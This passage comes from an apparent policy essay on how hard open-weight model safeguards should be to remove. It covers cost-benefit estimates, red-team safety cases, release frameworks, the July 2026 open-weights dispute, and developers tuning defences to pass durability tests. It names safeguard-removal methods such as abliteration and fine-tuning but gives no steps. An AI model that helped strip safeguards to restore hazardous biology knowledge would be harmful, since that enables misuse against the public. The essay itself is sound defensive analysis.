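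Extra durability adds no benefit until it excludes another group. To keep small groups out for the full four months, the safeguard has to cost about $32,000 to break on the day of release. To keep funded organisations out for that long, it has to cost about $810,000. A developer who has reached $32,000 but can't get near $810,000 should stop there, because anything in between wouldn't keep anyone else out for the full four months.

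### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the $1 million safeguard, which has an expected benefit of $17 million and costs $2 million.

| Assumption | Range tried | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if a funded organisation succeeds | $1 billion to $1 trillion | $3.5 million to $1.5 billion |
| Success with the model, relative to the alternative | 1 to 2.6 times as likely | $0 to $54 million |
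| Attempts by funded organisations | 0.1 to 1 a year | $5 million to $32 million |
| Time until an unprotected equal appears | 1 to 12 months | $4.2 million to $28 million |
| Chance that nobody posts a restored copy | 10% to 100% | $1.9 million to $18.9 million |
| True recovery cost | $10,000 to $1 million | $100,000 to $17 million |

The answer depends most on how much harm a funded organisation is assumed to cause if it succeeds. Varying this assumption changes the answer by a factor of more than 400, so two experts who agree about everything else could still set very different targets if one of them is picturing a pandemic. But the assumption doesn't change the decision here, since even the lowest figure exceeds the $2 million cost.

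Three other factors can reverse the decision: how much the model helps, whether someone posts a copy, and whether the safeguard is as hard to break as the developer thinks. The developer can investigate the first and last before release, so most of the testing budget should go to them. The estimate of how hard the safeguard is to break deserves particular suspicion, because Qi and colleagues easily overturned published results.

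The comparison with other measures is also close. In this example, the safeguard removes a third of the risk for a third of a year and has a 90% chance of holding, so it removes about 10% of one year's risk. A $2 million programme to screen DNA orders would remove as much risk if it made every group 10% less likely to succeed for a year, and more if it lasted longer. It would also work against people using other models.

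The result also depends on what the developer would have done without the safeguard. The $17 million estimate applies only if it would have published the model anyway. If it would have kept the weights private until an equally capable model without a safeguard appeared, the safeguard prevents no harm, because there would have been no copies to misuse, and publishing adds risk. If there is a one-in-five chance that the safeguard costs only $200 to break, the release adds about $3.8 million in expected harm. The developer has to justify that harm by what honest users gain from having the model four months earlier.

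### Making a safety case

A developer can try to convince others that it has met a target by making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for a closed AI assistant. In it, experts compile a set of harmful requests, and a red team paid to defeat the safeguards tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how many requests each red-team member gets answered over time and uses the results to estimate the risk to the public.

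The argument depends on how good the red team is. Clymer and colleagues want its members to be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, with at least the same resources and information. The developer should pay them large sums for succeeding, and they shouldn't own shares in the company or have any other reason to hold back.

Two parts of this argument fail once the weights are public. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, but thousands of people already remove them from open-weight models. The argument also relies on the developer to fix problems within a month. That was soon enough in one simulation with example figures, where risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after someone found a trick that defeated every safeguard. But the developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access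 as a last resort, as the developer of a closed model always can.

The safety case for an open-weight model therefore has to hold for the whole protection period from the day of release. For the model in the worked example, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the withheld biology costs at least $1 million | Outside teams with that much to spend tried and failed | Anyone restores it for less, or publishes a much cheaper method |
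| Nobody will post a restored copy for four months | Few people who could restore it have a reason to | A restored copy appears |
| No unprotected model is as capable | Testers compared it with rival models after removing their safeguards | A rival releases an equal, or one leaks |
| The developer hasn't published a way round the safeguard | The base checkpoint has the same gap in its knowledge | The developer releases an unfiltered version |

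Rosati and colleagues set out what a guarantee of durability must specify: which attacks it covers, which data the attacker may use, what counts as recovery, and which models it applies to. The guarantee must also specify whether it holds for every one of those models, only on average, or with a certain probability. Otherwise, a developer could test one version and publish another that happens to be easier to break.

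That claim is also expensive to support. Testers have to spend about $1 million on an attack that fails, and even then another team might have succeeded. For the same money, 100 teams could each spend $10,000 attacking a weaker safeguard, so a developer can support a modest target much more convincingly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do after realistic tampering. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators more bluntly in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

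If one of the claims fails after release, the developer can't withdraw the model, but it can warn the people responsible for biological defences, hold back its next model and ask hosting sites to take down restored copies. It should commit to these steps before the release, when it has less reason to argue that a failure doesn't matter.

### What release frameworks ask for

Current frameworks don't give developers a number to aim for. The most detailed one for open-weight models, by Tse and colleagues, sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk would be broadly acceptable even if someone stripped the model's safeguards, so the developer can publish it in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as releasing the model in stages or to approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

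Durability hardly matters in the green zone, because the test assumes the safeguards are gone. It matters most for a yellow-zone model whose developer wants to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues say the remaining risk then depends largely on whether the safety training survives further training, but they don't say how much further training it should survive. They recommend an overall judgement that weighs who can use the model, what it can do and how well society could cope. They also advise developers to repeat the relevant tests after any major change to the data, training methods or tools.

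The duties that Tse and colleagues list from the EU's Code of Practice don't include a numerical level of durability either.

Companies' policies are often vague even about who the attackers are. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies that 12 developers had published by April 2026. Amazon's policy refers to someone who isn't an expert in the subject, and Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers. Zhang adds that most of the detailed descriptions come from companies that keep their weights private, while major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have largely published none.

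The AI company Magic came closest to naming a figure. Its policy describes a talented computer-science undergraduate spending three months and $1 million of computing on an attack against critical infrastructure. One could infer from this attack budget that a safeguard against such a person should cost more than $1 million to break, but Zhang quotes no passage that sets a required level of durability.

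Even a budget is hard to agree on. Zhang cites a RAND Corporation report in which a skilled individual working alone has up to $10,000 and a few weeks, while Clymer and colleagues allow a novice almost $30,000. A safeguard that costs $15,000 to break would stop the first person but not necessarily the second. Descriptions of skill also go out of date quickly. Zhang puts abliteration and fine-tuning in the second-highest of five skill levels, although free software now lets people without that expertise abliterate a model in minutes.

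### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, American companies argued publicly about conditions on open releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the argument to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models.

Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published their letter against restrictions on 24 July (Fortune, 2026). They accepted that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix more weaknesses in open models. They wanted safety rules based on demonstrated harms and warned against "premature restrictions". OpenAI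 and Google signed within days, but Anthropic didn't.

Amodei replied in a statement from Anthropic that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He pointed out that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. Instead, he wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and he thought the testing would have to be global to work. He also disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, an attacker with a very capable model might work quickly while the defence took years.

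Critics suspected a commercial motive. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks was among those who warned that stricter scrutiny could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, noted that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model and accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

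Neither the letter nor Anthropic's statement sets a required level of durability, and the dispute is hard to settle without one. Depending on the pass mark, mandatory testing could have little effect or amount to a ban. If regulators required every open model to have a safeguard that costs $1 million to break, they would in effect ban open models, because nobody has demonstrated such a safeguard.

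The benefit rule suggests a narrower requirement. Testers would remove the safeguards and measure how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. If it adds little, as OpenAI concluded about gpt-oss, the developer could publish without meeting any durability target. This would exempt most small companies and universities, which addresses much of Sacks's concern. It wouldn't help a company whose open model is the most capable available, which is the release its closed competitors would most like to prevent.

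Some open-weight developers are looking for a compromise. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes safety tests, staged releases, support for defenders, and research into separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. Amodei also said that research on training models in separable modules is promising.

### Training to the test

Developers may meet a numerical target without making the model safer. *TamperBench*'s tests of Booster showed that a defence tuned against a weak attack can fail under a stronger one. If a model had to withstand 10,000 steps of a published attack, its developer could pass the test by rewriting the weights to slow that attack, as Rosati and colleagues did. A different attack could still break the released model in an afternoon.

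A regulator can reduce this problem by setting the target as a recovery cost and letting testers choose how to attack. A trick that blocks one method then helps little, because the testers can switch to another. The testers should also keep some of their methods and test questions secret. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's requests, except to patch specific flaws, so that the safeguards don't become tuned to one team's habits. For an open-weight model, the regulator could go further by having a new team attack the weights after the developer has finished all training.

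Secrecy makes it hard for a developer to challenge a result and prevents other researchers from repeating the test. Testers could publish their methods after a delay and replace them with new ones. But they would still judge recovery by a score on substitute questions, so a developer could pass by making the model bad at that kind of question.

Developers would still be tempted to train for the test if the target left out the number. They already choose their own attacks and decide when to stop testing, and that test is even easier to train for. With a stated recovery cost, outsiders can at least prove a developer wrong by breaking the safeguard for less.
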